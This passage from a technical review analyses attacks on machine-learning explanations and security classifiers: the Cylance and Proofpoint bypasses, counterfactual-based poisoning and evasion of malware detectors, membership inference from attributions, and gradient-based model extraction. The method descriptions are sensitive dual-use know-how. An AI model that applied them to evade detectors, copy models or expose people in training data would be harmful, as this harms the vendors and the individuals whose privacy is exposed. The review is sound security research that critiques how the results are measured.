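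Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July and sent out a patch on 21 July. It added controls against tampering with features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. These measures all concern the model and its inputs, and none of them hides the score or the log.

Cylance said it had fully fixed the vulnerability. CERT expected the patch to stop the published bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". CERT based this judgement on experience with facial recognition and the vision systems of self-driving cars, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether files are equally easy to manipulate. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had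 told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not verify this.

The second detector, Proofpoint Email Protection, was a spam filter that wrote its scores into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. Researchers found that someone who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the classifier and use it to write emails that would score well. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634. Its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), was published on 30 March 2020 and covers versions up to 8 September 2019. The entry classifies the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", which is a poor fit for a flaw that let outsiders read a score.

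Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the vulnerability as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. The exposed score was an interim value in an engine called MLX, and the product did not use it directly to block spam. MLX played no part in detecting viruses. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of its customers also used a newer engine that updated its scoring for each recipient in real time.

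These are good reasons to doubt that an email written to get past the copied model would reach a Proofpoint customer, but weaker reasons to doubt that the model was copied. An interim score can still show which wording makes an email look like spam, and a copy can remain useful through many small rule changes. Proofpoint also classes the exploit code as functional in its severity rating.

Proofpoint recommended that customers check recipients' addresses before accepting mail, so that fewer messages carrying the header would leave their systems. Customers could also remove the header, which the company said would not make the filter less effective because the header mainly lets customers see the scoring in other systems. Unlike Cylance, which changed its classifier and left the channel open, Proofpoint could offer to close the channel without changing the classifier.

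### Whether a score counts as an explanation

The Cylance and Proofpoint scores included no reasons, so they were more detailed predictions rather than explanations. But an attacker can often work out the reasons from scores, just as three scores were enough to recover the example classifier's weights.

The result is what Oksuz and colleagues call an attacker-derived explanation. They point out that attacks using such explanations can continue after a provider disables its explanation endpoint. Deriving an explanation for a detector with thousands of features takes many queries, so a ready-made one could still save an attacker a lot of work.

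The 2019 cases therefore provide little evidence of how much an explanation helps an attacker. Cylance's case provides almost none, since the researchers had the model itself. The cases do show that outsiders study the diagnostic output of security products and that vendors have had to respond.

### The 2020 precursor

Aditya Kuppa and Nhien-An Le-Khac of University College Dublin began by falsifying explanations. In *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* (2020), they pointed out that earlier attacks on explanation methods assumed white-box access. Their own attack targeted gradient-based explanations without that access. They tested it on three security datasets, each with its own model.

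One version of the attack changed both the classifier's prediction and the explanation, so a harmful file could pass with a plausible reason attached. The other changed only the explanation. An analyst would then receive a correct alert with the wrong evidence, and might search the wrong part of the file or dismiss the alert as a mistake. Kuppa and Le-Khac described the damage in terms of three properties an explanation should have: consistency, correctness and confidence.

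Mia and Pritom (2025) broadened this line of work in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, trying six attacks on SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients in detectors for phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent websites.

### One kind of explanation, four attacks

A year after the precursor, *Adversarial XAI Methods in Cybersecurity* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2021) examines what an attacker can gain from a truthful explanation. The attacker has black-box access to an interface that returns a prediction and a counterfactual, and uses the counterfactuals for membership inference, extraction, poisoning and evasion. The four experiments have different targets and data, so their percentages can't be ranked.

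The pair presented the paper in a webinar in September 2023. In its announcement, *Adversarial XAI methods in Cybersecurity* (2023), the Signal Processing Society promised a discussion of what the attacks mean for large language models.

#### Membership inference on leaked passwords

The first experiment used leaked passwords and nearest-neighbour models. A nearest-neighbour model stores labelled examples and gives each new record the label of the closest one. Counterfactuals suit this method because one query yields two examples with opposite labels.

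In the case of the example classifier, a nearest-neighbour model trained only on the input (1, 1), labelled "flagged", would flag everything. Once the attacker adds the counterfactual (0.76, 0.68), labelled "unflagged", the model's boundary becomes 3a + 4b = 6, the line halfway between the two points. The classifier's real boundary is 3a + 4b = 5, so a single explained query gives the attacker a line with the right slope, only 0.2 away from the real one.

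At 1,000 queries, the attack that used counterfactuals reached 73.17% accuracy, compared with 54.17% and 49.46% for two baselines. If half the test cases were positive, the weaker baseline was no more accurate than random guessing.

The gap is large, but the task was to link leaked accounts, whereas the standard test is to determine whether the target model trained on a record. Reused passwords make accounts easier to link, so an attacker could link two accounts correctly even if the target had trained on neither. To attribute the success to training, an experiment would have to show that the attack gives different results on similar records the target had not seen.

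Average accuracy also doesn't show how the errors are split between members and non-members. Suppose a test has equal numbers of each. An attack that correctly labels 73.17% of the members and wrongly labels 26.83% of the non-members as members has an accuracy of 73.17%. An attack that finds only 46.34% of the members but never labels a non-member as a member has the same accuracy. The second attack is far more dangerous to the people it labels as members, because it is always right about them.

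The first attack becomes almost useless when members are rare. If one record in 100 is a member, then among 10,000 records it flags about 73 members and 2,656 non-members, so fewer than 3% of the flagged records are members. Some of these errors may also be high-confidence, but the average counts them the same as near-ties. Reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate would have separated confident errors from near-ties.

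*Explanations Leak* (2026) returns to the standard question and tests counterfactuals with shadow models, whose members the attacker knows. Exposing counterfactuals made the membership attacks highly effective and substantially weakened the protection from differential privacy.

#### Extraction of a network detector

In their extraction attack, Kuppa and Le-Khac used the CICIDS17 dataset to copy a detector of malicious network traffic. The detector was based on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic rebuilds it well and unusual traffic badly, so a large rebuilding error is a sign of an anomaly. If, for example, the detector raises an alert when the error exceeds 0.5, a counterfactual for a connection with an error of 0.9 is a similar connection with an error just under 0.5, which shows the attacker where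 the alerts stop.

The attack trained the surrogate by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. A student can learn more from a confidence of 0.88 than from the label "flagged" alone, because the confidence also reflects how clear the case was. Counterfactuals add examples near the decision boundary, where a surrogate is most likely to make mistakes.

The surrogate reached an accuracy of 93.54%, against 78.91% and 53.89% for the baselines. Oksuz and colleagues describe the baselines as a prediction-only method and a distillation method, so the comparison is more informative than one with random guessing. However, it cleanly measures the extra leakage from counterfactuals only if everything else stayed the same.

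These figures measure accuracy on the true labels, not fidelity (agreement with the target's predictions), so it is harder to tell how closely the surrogate copied the target. The paper also gives two different accuracies for the extraction target, 98.02% in one table and 92.27% in another.

The difference affects the conclusion. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. It also can't be smaller than the difference between their accuracies. If both models faced the same test inputs, the limits are as follows:

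| Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Lowest possible fidelity | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.02% | 93.54% | 91.56% | 95.52% |
| 92.27% | 93.54% | 85.81% | 98.73% |

With the higher figure, the copy must be fairly good. With the lower one, the copy is more accurate than the model it imitates, and the two could disagree on between about one input in 80 and one in seven. That may not matter to a thief who wants a working detector, but it would matter to an attacker who wants to rehearse evasion on the copy, because the disagreements could include the inputs that decide whether the attack works.

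A surrogate that always answers "harmless" also scores well if most of the test traffic is harmless. *Cutpurse* (2026), a later study of explanation-guided extraction on tabular data, measures surrogate fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's answers match the target's. This removes the uncertainty about the target's accuracy, but an unbalanced test set can still inflate the score.

#### Poisoning of malware classifiers

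In the poisoning experiment, the counterfactuals helped the attacker corrupt the training of malware classifiers. Counterfactuals show which features change a verdict from "malicious" to "harmless". An attacker can add those features to training files labelled harmless, and the next version of the classifier may learn to treat them as a sign of safety. Malware with the same features is then more likely to pass.

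For boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, the reported drop in accuracy ranged from 62.4% to 87.24% when poison made up 0.5% to 2% of the training data. In a training set of 10,000 files, that would be 50 to 200 files. This share of poison is far smaller than in the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison.

After a fall this large, even a classifier that began at 100% accuracy would be left with at most 37.6%, which is worse than random guessing on an even mixture of harmless and malicious files. The developer would notice such a failure at once if it applied to ordinary files. The figures make more sense as accuracy on files that the attacker had prepared, in which case they measure the success of a backdoor rather than general damage to the classifier. The accuracy on untouched files is then essential to know, because a backdoor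 has to leave it intact.

The attacker also has to get the poisoned files into the training set with the intended labels. Malware detection is more exposed to poisoning than most fields because its developers need fresh files from outside, but a developer who checks labels independently could still reject many of the poisoned files.

#### Evasion of antivirus engines

The fourth experiment tested how often malware could get past two antivirus engines. The reported evasion rates were 65.23% and 41.89%. These rates differ by more than 23 points, so neither is a good guide to how often malware would evade a third engine.

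The lower rate gives a defender little protection, because an attacker can make several versions of the same program. If each version had an independent 41.89% chance of passing, two versions would give a 66% chance of at least one passing, and three would give 80%. Real versions resemble each other, so their chances are not independent, and each extra attempt would probably add less.

The Cylance bypass reportedly succeeded about 85% of the time without counterfactuals, so a high evasion rate alone can't establish that the explanation caused it. Testing that would require the same attacker to modify the same files with and without the counterfactuals, within the same number of attempts, and to check that every modified file still ran and did its harm. The figures also don't show that the earlier method was better, because the products and files were different.

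#### The noise defence

Kuppa and Le-Khac also tested a defence that adds random noise to hinder extraction. The noise reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 95.6% to 18.22%. The 95.6% baseline differs from the 93.54% in the main extraction result, so the two results can't be treated as one series of measurements.

An accuracy of 18.22% is also suspiciously low if the surrogate chose only between "normal" and "anomalous", because an attacker who noticed the low accuracy could reverse every answer and be right 81.78% of the time. If the task had many classes, the attacker could not do this, and 18.22% could just mean that the copy was poor.

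Noise also makes the advice worse for honest users. Suppose the service adds 0.1 to both features of the counterfactual (0.76, 0.68). The result, (0.86, 0.78), scores 2.58 + 3.12 − 5 = 0.7, so the classifier still flags it and the advice is wrong. If the service subtracts 0.1 from both features instead, the new point is safely unflagged, but reaching it takes a change of about 0.54 when 0.4 would have been enough.

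The attacker may be able to remove some of the noise. If the service draws new, independent noise around the same counterfactual for every request, averaging 100 answers reduces the typical error to a tenth. The service can prevent this by returning the same noisy answer whenever someone repeats an input, but an attacker could then query many neighbouring inputs and fit a smooth boundary through the answers. A fair test of the defence would let the attacker try both averaging and boundary fitting.

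## Membership inference from feature attributions

The password experiment left open whether an explanation can show that a model was trained on a particular record. Feature attributions offer a way to test this, because training on a record can change the size of its attributions.

### How training leaves a trace

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on the training records. A correctly classified record still contributes some error, and it contributes more when the model's confidence in the right answer is 0.6 than when it is 0.9. Training therefore tends to keep moving the decision boundary away from the training records, while records outside the training set have no direct effect on the boundary.

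Suppose the developer trains the example classifier on the input (1, 0.6), labelled "flagged". The input scores 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.60, or 0.40 below the target of 1. A standard training step multiplies this shortfall by a step size, say 0.5, to get 0.20. It then adds 0.20 to the constant, and 0.20 times each feature's value to that feature's weight. The weight for a rises from 3 to 3.2, the weight for b from 4 to 4.12, and the constant from −5 to −4.8. The input now scores 0.87, and its distance from the boundary has roughly doubled, from 0.08 to 0.17.

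The gradient of the probability shrinks with distance from the boundary, because the probability flattens out near 0 and 1. Under the original weights, this gradient is (0.31, 0.42) at (1, 1), which is 0.4 from the boundary, and (0.72, 0.96) at (1, 0.6), which is only 0.08 away. An attacker who sees a small gradient can guess "member". The gradient of the score z would not help, since it is (3, 4) everywhere. If the service already returns the probability, the gradient adds nothing in this example, because the probability alone determines how much the gradient has shrunk.

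Training on a record can also leave too small a difference between it and other records for an attacker to use. The training step on (1, 0.6) raised that input's score by 0.47, but it also raised the score of (0.9, 0.7), which the developer never trained on, by 0.46. A model with two features can't move the boundary away from one record without also moving it away from nearby records.

Records overlap less when they have hundreds of features. For example, a linear model of shopping records might have one feature per item, set to 1 if the customer bought it and 0 if not. A training step on a customer with 30 items raises that customer's score by 31 units, one for each item and one for the constant. The same step raises the score of another customer who shares three of those items by only 4 units.

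The other requirement is overfitting, meaning the model does better on its training records than on new ones. If it does equally well on both, members and non-members will usually look alike.

### A threshold on the variance

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, turned this difference into an attack. They summarise an attribution v by its variance across features,

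Var(v) = Σ (vᵢ − v̄)²,

where v̄ is the average of the feature scores, and answer "member" if the variance is at most a threshold τ. For the two gradients above, the variances are about 0.006 and 0.029, so a threshold of 0.01 makes (1, 1) a member and (1, 0.6) a non-member. Variance serves here as a measure of size, and the sum of the absolute feature scores worked equally well in their experiments.

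Finding the best possible threshold τ requires knowing which data points are members, so Shokri and colleagues use that threshold only to estimate the worst case. A real attacker can train a shadow model on similar data, find the threshold that works best on that model and apply it to the target. With three shadow models, the attack was nearly as accurate as with the best possible threshold.

The attack was tested on neural networks for six datasets. Half the records in each test were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

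| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Did gradient variance reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
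| Adult (census) | 24 or 104 (the paper gives both) | 85% | 85% | No |

Even when the attack succeeded, its accuracy was modest. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) reports a maximum of 60%.

The failures on Hospital and Adult fit the theory, since those models barely overfit. Attacks that used the model's error instead of its explanation also failed there. Low overfitting can't explain the failure on the photographs, because the CIFAR-100 model overfits more than any other in the table. Shokri and colleagues found that gradient variance differs widely between images, which hides the smaller difference between members and non-members.

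Tests on synthetic data with between 1 and 10,000 features showed the effect of dimension more directly. Up to about 100 features, gradient size had almost no correlation with membership. A correlation appeared with thousands of features, then weakened as more were added and the models could no longer fit even their training data. Longer training, which increases overfitting, made the attack more accurate.

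Integrated Gradients gave similar results to plain gradients. An attack network given the whole attribution instead of only its variance did slightly better but still performed very poorly on CIFAR-10, Hospital and Adult.

When Shokri and colleagues gave an attack network the explanation, the prediction and the error together, it did no better than with the strongest of the three alone. By this measure, the explanation leaks almost nothing extra to an attacker who already has a better signal. It matters more when a service returns only a label and an explanation, because the attacker then has no confidence scores to use.

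### Why LIME and SmoothGrad looked safe

The same attack did no better than guessing against LIME and SmoothGrad. The LIME test was small because each explanation took several seconds to compute. It used only Purchase and Texas, with models trained on 1,000 records and the attack run on 2,000. The plain gradient attack also failed on Purchase in this smaller test, so the Purchase result is weak evidence that LIME resists the attack. The Texas result is stronger evidence, because the gradient attack worked even better on Texas in this test than in the full-sized one.

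Shokri and colleagues suspect that both methods resist the attack because they query the model on altered copies of the input that look unlike real data, and training has not determined how the model should behave on such copies. They consider this a flaw in the explanations as much as a protection, because a good explanation of a prediction should reflect whether the model has memorised the record.

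Their test also covers only one way to use the numbers. XposedMIA's estimate of the distance to the boundary is another.

### Likelihood ratios instead of one threshold

A single threshold works badly on images because some images have large gradients whether or not the model trained on them. In 2024, Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, solved this by comparing each image with itself. Their attack on a record x has four steps:

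1. Draw a set of similar data and train two shadow models on it, one with x included and one without.
2. Compute the attribution for x under both models and note its variance.
3. Repeat with new sets of data, then fit one normal distribution to the "in" variances and another to the "out" variances.
4. Get the target's attribution for x, compute its variance v and take the ratio of the two likelihoods.

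The ratio is

Λ(x) = p(v | N(μ_in, σ²_in)) / p(v | N(μ_out, σ²_out)),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each fitted distribution. The attacker answers "member" when Λ is above a threshold, and a higher threshold gives fewer false accusations.

Suppose the attribution variance for one image averages 2 in models that trained on it and 3 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. If the variance in the target model is 1.8, the likelihood ratio is e^2.8, or about 16, in favour of membership. For a second image with averages of 7 and 8 and the same standard deviations, a variance of 6.8 gives the same ratio. A single threshold of 2.5 would classify the first image as a member and the second as a non-member.

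Huang and colleagues also tested versions that replace the variance with the attribution's L1 norm (the sum of the absolute scores) or L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared scores). The L1 version was generally the strongest. They attacked pretrained vision transformers, a type of image network, that they had fine-tuned on a further dataset, and tried to determine whether an image was in that further dataset.

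The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with an attribution that multiplies each input value by its gradient. AUC is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a random member gets a higher attack score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Attack | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
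|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold on variance | 0.559 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| Likelihood ratio on variance | 0.613 | 2.5% | 12.0% |
| Likelihood ratio on L1 norm | 0.639 | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| Likelihood ratio on the model's error | 0.570 | 5.4% | 9.5% |

The single-threshold attack has an AUC above 0.5, but at low false-positive rates it correctly identifies members at almost the same rate as it misclassifies non-members, much as guessing would. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the L1 attack identifies nearly 80 times as many members, though its AUC is only 0.08 higher.

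The attack that uses the model's error needs the record's true label, while the attribution attacks do not. When an attribution attack outperforms it, the result shows that an attribution can be a strong signal on its own, but not how much an attacker who already has the error would gain by adding the explanation. Huang and colleagues leave that question open.

The results also varied by dataset and explanation method. With saliency maps, the L1 attack found 21% of members at the 0.1% setting on Food 101, a set of food photographs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. On German traffic signs it found 1.2%. A gradient-based approximation to SHAP leaked the least, at most 0.6% of members on any of the five datasets.

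The attacker also has to train shadow models with and without each record of interest. Fine-tuning takes less computation than training from scratch, but checking thousands of people would still take a lot.

### Perturbing what the attribution marks

In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) first found that attributions added little to membership inference. They compared an attack network given the target's error and its attribution with an attack that used only the model's output. On CIFAR-100, the output-only attack identified 0.5% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The attack with explanations identified between 0.3% and 0.6%, depending on which of seven explanation methods was used. Explanations made similarly little difference on three other image datasets.

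An attacker can also use the attribution to choose which pixels to alter, rather than as direct evidence of membership. The attacker replaces the most important pixels, a few at first and then more, with a weighted average of their neighbours, and records the model's confidence at each level. The attacker repeats this starting from the least important pixels. The recorded confidences form a trajectory. A statistical test selects the trajectories that are related to membership, and an attack network learns from shadow models what members' trajectories look like.

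Members generally lose more confidence than non-members when the important pixels are removed. They usually start with higher confidence, so they have further to fall. For example, a member might drop from 0.99 to 0.60 while a similar non-member drops from 0.80 to 0.55. The member's larger drop is compatible with the idea that members lie far from the boundary, since the model is still more confident about the member after the removal.

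Crude replacements, such as blacking out pixels, produce images unlike anything the model has seen. A fall in confidence could then come from the strangeness of the image rather than the loss of an important feature. Replacing pixels with the average of their neighbours reduces this problem.

Oksuz and colleagues report that, in a representative CIFAR-100 setting, the attack reached an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 across the seven explanation methods and found 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The methods included LIME and SmoothGrad, which had looked safe against variance thresholding. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the model's confidences, knows its architecture and has data from the same distribution, but found that leakage remained severe when the attacker lacked the last two.

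The narrow range of AUCs is a reason to doubt that the explanations account for most of the attack's success. SHAP and Grad-CAM produce very different maps, yet the attack succeeds about equally well with either. Liu and colleagues' ablation supports this doubt. They removed the explanation and had the attacker divide the image into segments and perturb those instead, and the attack still beat older ones by a wide margin. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that the explanation and the repeated queries both contribute. The rise from about 0.5% to between 2.2% and 3.7% is therefore the gain from the whole procedure, and the explanation accounts for only part of it.

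A provider that stops returning explanations would remove at most that share, and less if the attacker runs LIME from outside.

### What a 0.1% false-positive rate means

The same attack looks alarming by its AUC, which is above 0.9, and harmless by its true-positive rate, which is 3% at a low false-positive rate. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones so loose that the attacker would label half the non-members as members. The 3% is measured at a strict threshold, where the attacker labels a record as a member only when nearly certain.

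If Liu and colleagues' attack were run on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, it would correctly identify 220 to 370 members and wrongly flag 10 non-members. About 96% or 97% of the people it flagged would therefore have been in the training data. It would miss nearly all members, but the few hundred it identified would still lose their privacy.

As with the password attack, the accusations become less reliable when members are rare. If an attacker checks a million candidates and 1% of them are members, the attack still finds 220 to 370 of the 10,000 members. But it also wrongly accuses 0.1% of the 990,000 non-members, or 990 people, so only 18% to 27% of its accusations are correct.

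The harm depends on what the attacker wants. A blackmailer who needs to be sure would be wrong about most people on the list. For an insurer looking for people who were probably in a cancer study, the list would raise the chance that a given person took part from 1% to around 20%, which may be enough to do harm.

The false-positive rate would have to be 0.001% to bring the number of wrong accusations back to about 10. An experiment with 10,000 non-members can't measure a rate that low, because it would produce only 0.1 false positives on average. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean only about 10 false positives among 10,000 non-members, or about one among 1,000. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and at 0.1% or lower where the sample is large enough.

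### Labels only

Yao Ma and colleagues (2024) designed an attack for services that return only a label. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attacker works out which features matter and uses them to choose altered copies of the record, with a limit of 500 queries. The attacker then uses the share of copies that keep the original label as a substitute for the missing confidence score. If 450 of 500 copies keep the label, the share is 0.9, which suggests that the record lies well inside its class.

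The attack gets high precision by targeting only records that seem especially vulnerable, which makes its success rate hard to compare with those of other attacks. If an attacker targets 100 of 10,000 members and correctly identifies 80, the attack finds 80% of the members it tried but 0.8% of all members. The first figure is useful to someone with an unusual record, and the second to a provider estimating the total damage. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to report how an attack selects its targets and whether a real attacker would have the information to do so.

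### Released global surrogates

A global surrogate gives the attacker a second model to attack. *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, 2025) compares membership attacks on random forests and neural networks with the same attacks on surrogates of those models. Its surrogates come from TREPAN, which fits a decision tree to an enlarged version of the original training data, using the target model's predictions as labels. The tree is meant to describe the model, but it can therefore also pick up details of the training records.

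In one condition, the attacker had real records from the same source with 10% noise added. In the other, the attacker knew only the number of features and trained shadow models on random data. The table shows the share of members found by an attack that uses the model's confidence scores.

| Target | Attacker's data | Members found by attacking the model | Members found by attacking the surrogate |
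|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | Noisy real records | 67% | 72% |
| Adult, neural network | Noisy real records | 53% | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | Random | 36% | 77% |
| Adult, neural network | Random | 32% | 76% |
| Bank (credit records), neural network | Noisy real records | 25% | 72% |

On the Adult dataset, the surrogate helped attackers most when they had the least prior knowledge. Attackers with good data could already get much of the information from the original model. The surrogate did not always help, however. One label-only attack on synthetic data found 90% of members when it targeted the neural network and 83% when it targeted the surrogate.

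An attack can find every member by answering "member" for every record, so precision, the share of "member" answers that are correct, also matters. On Adult, precision stayed the same or rose when the attack moved to the surrogate, ending at 78% to 80%. On Bank it fell from 79% to 65%, so part of the large increase in members found there came from answering "member" more often. Even 80% precision is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tested records were members. If 80% were, random guesses would be equally precise. Reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate would avoid this problem.

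### Differences between explanations, models and data

The studies so far use different targets and measures, so their results can't be used to rank explanation methods. *DeepLeak* (2026) notes that the field had no unified way to benchmark membership leakage across these methods. Müssener and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison by testing several methods on the same decision trees, random forests and neural networks. They used three versions of both heart disease and census records, with all features, only the numeric ones and only the categorical ones. Their abstract lists SHAP, LIME and DiCE (a counterfactual generator), but they report no attack on LIME.

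The SHAP attack was highly accurate for every combination of model and data tested, but the attacker needs SHAP dependence plots as well as an ordinary SHAP report. The plot for each feature shows every training record's value and the Shapley value it received. The attacker gets the Shapley values for a target record and looks for an exact match in each plot. If every feature has a match, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

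This works because Shapley values in a complicated model are almost unique to each record. When features interact, the value for a also depends on b, so accidental matches are rare. In the example classifier, the value for a doesn't depend on b, so matches are easier to find. The input (1, 1) has Shapley values of 1.5 and 2.0, but (1, 0.3) also gets 1.5 for a, and (0.2, 1) also gets 2.0 for b. If those two records were in the training data, an attacker would wrongly conclude that (1, 1) was too.

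The chart in the SHAP result contains the training data, so the attack would work even if the model had not overfitted. We can therefore infer little from this result about a service that returns Shapley values only for the caller's own input.

For DiCE, Müssener and colleagues chose the setting that returns native counterfactuals from the training data. The attacker requests counterfactuals for the target record, then for each counterfactual returned. If the target record comes back, it must be in the training data. The attack's accuracy was above 60% in every case, but it missed more members when the model put most records in one class, as the neural network did.

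The type of model mattered most for individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a line for each training record to show how its prediction changes as one feature varies. An attacker who can query the model redraws the lines for a target record and checks whether they appear in the plots. The attack was very accurate against neural networks and random forests. It was less accurate against decision trees, and sometimes no better than guessing, because the trees predicted only 0 or 1 and many records shared the same lines.

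The data mattered most for partial dependence plots, which average those lines but can still show which feature values occur in the training data. The attacker answers "member" if every value in the target record appears in the plots. This attack beat guessing on the complete and numeric heart disease data, where many values were rare. On the categorical versions, every value appeared in the plots, so the attack classified every record as a member.

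## Model extraction from gradients and feature attributions

Membership inference depends on small traces that training leaves in an explanation, but extraction can be much more direct because a gradient reveals part of the model itself. For the example classifier, one gradient gives the weights (3, 4) and one score then gives the constant, −5, so an attacker can copy the model exactly. But most deployed models are not linear, so a gradient describes them only near one input.

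### Solving for a network's hidden units

An attacker can read all 784 weights of a linear model of 784-pixel images from a single gradient. With ordinary predictions, the attacker needs 784 of them, because each supplies only one number. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended the linear result to a small neural network.

Their network has two layers and h hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. This on-off rule is called ReLU. The network's output is

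f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0),

where Aᵢ is the list of weights inside unit i and wᵢ is the weight on that unit's output. Take a network with two units:

f(a, b) = max(3a + 4b, 0) − max(a − 2b, 0).

Its gradient depends only on which units are on. If the attacker holds b at 1 and increases a, the gradient changes twice:

| Value of a | Units that are on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Below −4/3 | None | (0, 0) |
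| Between −4/3 and 2 | 3a + 4b | (3, 4) |
| Above 2 | Both | (2, 6) |

The gradient jumps by (3, 4) and (−1, 2) between regions, and these are the weights of the two units. To find a jump, the attacker compares the gradients at the ends and the middle of a range, keeps a half whose end gradients differ, and repeats. Ten halvings of the range from −3 to 5 locate a jump to within 0.01.

A jump does not show which side of it the unit is active on. The jump of (−1, 2) fits −max(a − 2b, 0), which switches on at a = 2, but it also fits −max(2b − a, 0), which switches off there. The other unit has the same ambiguity, so there are four possible networks. At (4, 1) the real one outputs 14 and the others would output 16, 0 and −2, so one more output is enough to identify it. In general, Milli and colleagues solve 2h equations at this step.

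The procedure takes O(h log h) queries, regardless of the number of features. With 784 pixels and h = 100 hidden units, the network has 78,500 parameters. A query that returns the output and the gradient supplies 785 numbers, so any method needs at least about 100 queries. The binary searches add the logarithmic factor. With outputs alone, an attacker needs on the order of 78,500 queries.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows h, receives exact gradients and can query any point. It also assumes that the units contain no constants and that their weight lists are linearly independent, so there can't be more hidden units than features. A third unit in the two-feature example would break this condition. Milli and colleagues left open whether the result extends to networks with more layers.

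They also showed that the attack can work without an explanation interface if the attacker estimates each gradient from small changes in the output. For a 784-pixel image, each gradient takes 785 queries. Estimating gradients is much harder if the service returns only labels or rounded scores.

### Ten gradients against a thousand predictions

Practical image classifiers don't satisfy these assumptions, so Milli and colleagues trained a surrogate to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions, which are all an ordinary surrogate learns to match. Training minimised the squared difference between the two models' gradients at each queried image.

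With a convolutional network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, the surrogate reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 prediction-only queries. On CIFAR-10's photographs, the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by only about tenfold. Gradients smoothed with SmoothGrad worked practically as well as raw ones.

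The attacker trained these surrogates on images from the same dataset as the target's training images. When the attacker could query the target only with random noise, the copies of the convolutional network trained on MNIST were less accurate, but the advantage of gradients grew. Ten gradient queries produced a copy with 84% accuracy, compared with 71% from 10,000 prediction queries.

When the attacker didn't know the target's architecture, the benefit of gradients depended on the pairing of surrogate and target. Gradients still gave a tenfold saving when a VGG11 surrogate copied a ResNet-18 target, but they helped very little when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG11. All these results measure accuracy on the true labels, so they don't show how often the copy repeats the target's mistakes.

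### Inventing the queries

An attacker who wants to copy a medical classifier may have no medical images to send it. In a data-free attack, a generator network produces the images instead. It is trained to find inputs on which the target classifier and the attacker's copy, called the surrogate, give different outputs. The surrogate is then trained to match the target's outputs on those inputs, and the two training steps alternate.

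To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed, which depends partly on the target's gradient. DFME, an attack that uses only predictions, estimates this by nudging the image in a random direction and querying again. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) takes the target's gradient from the explanation instead.

Suppose the target is the example classifier and the surrogate's current score is 2a + 4b − 5. At (1, 1) the target scores 2 and the surrogate 1, so they disagree by 1. The target's gradient minus the surrogate's is (3, 4) − (2, 4) = (1, 0), so the generator should increase a and leave b alone. An attacker without the gradient might test the direction (0.6, 0.8). The disagreement grows at a rate of 0.6 in that direction, and DFME's formula then gives an estimate of (0.72, 0.96), which points more towards b than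 a. Estimates from many random directions average out to the right answer, but each one requires a query, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values instead of two.

The target in the CIFAR-10 experiment had an accuracy of 95.5%. The surrogates did as follows:

| Queries | MEGEX, with gradients | DFME, without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 72.1% | 33.6% |
| 10 million | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| 20 million | 92.3% | 80.6% |

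Most of this gain must come from the better directions, because skipping the extra queries only reduces the number per round from seven in DFME to six in MEGEX.

Oksuz and colleagues give slightly different figures for the same comparison in their survey. DFME reached 81.13% accuracy after 20 million queries, and MEGEX reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million. Most services don't allow even 2.5 million queries. In Grosse and colleagues' survey of practitioners, at most 16.7% of respondents allowed that many.

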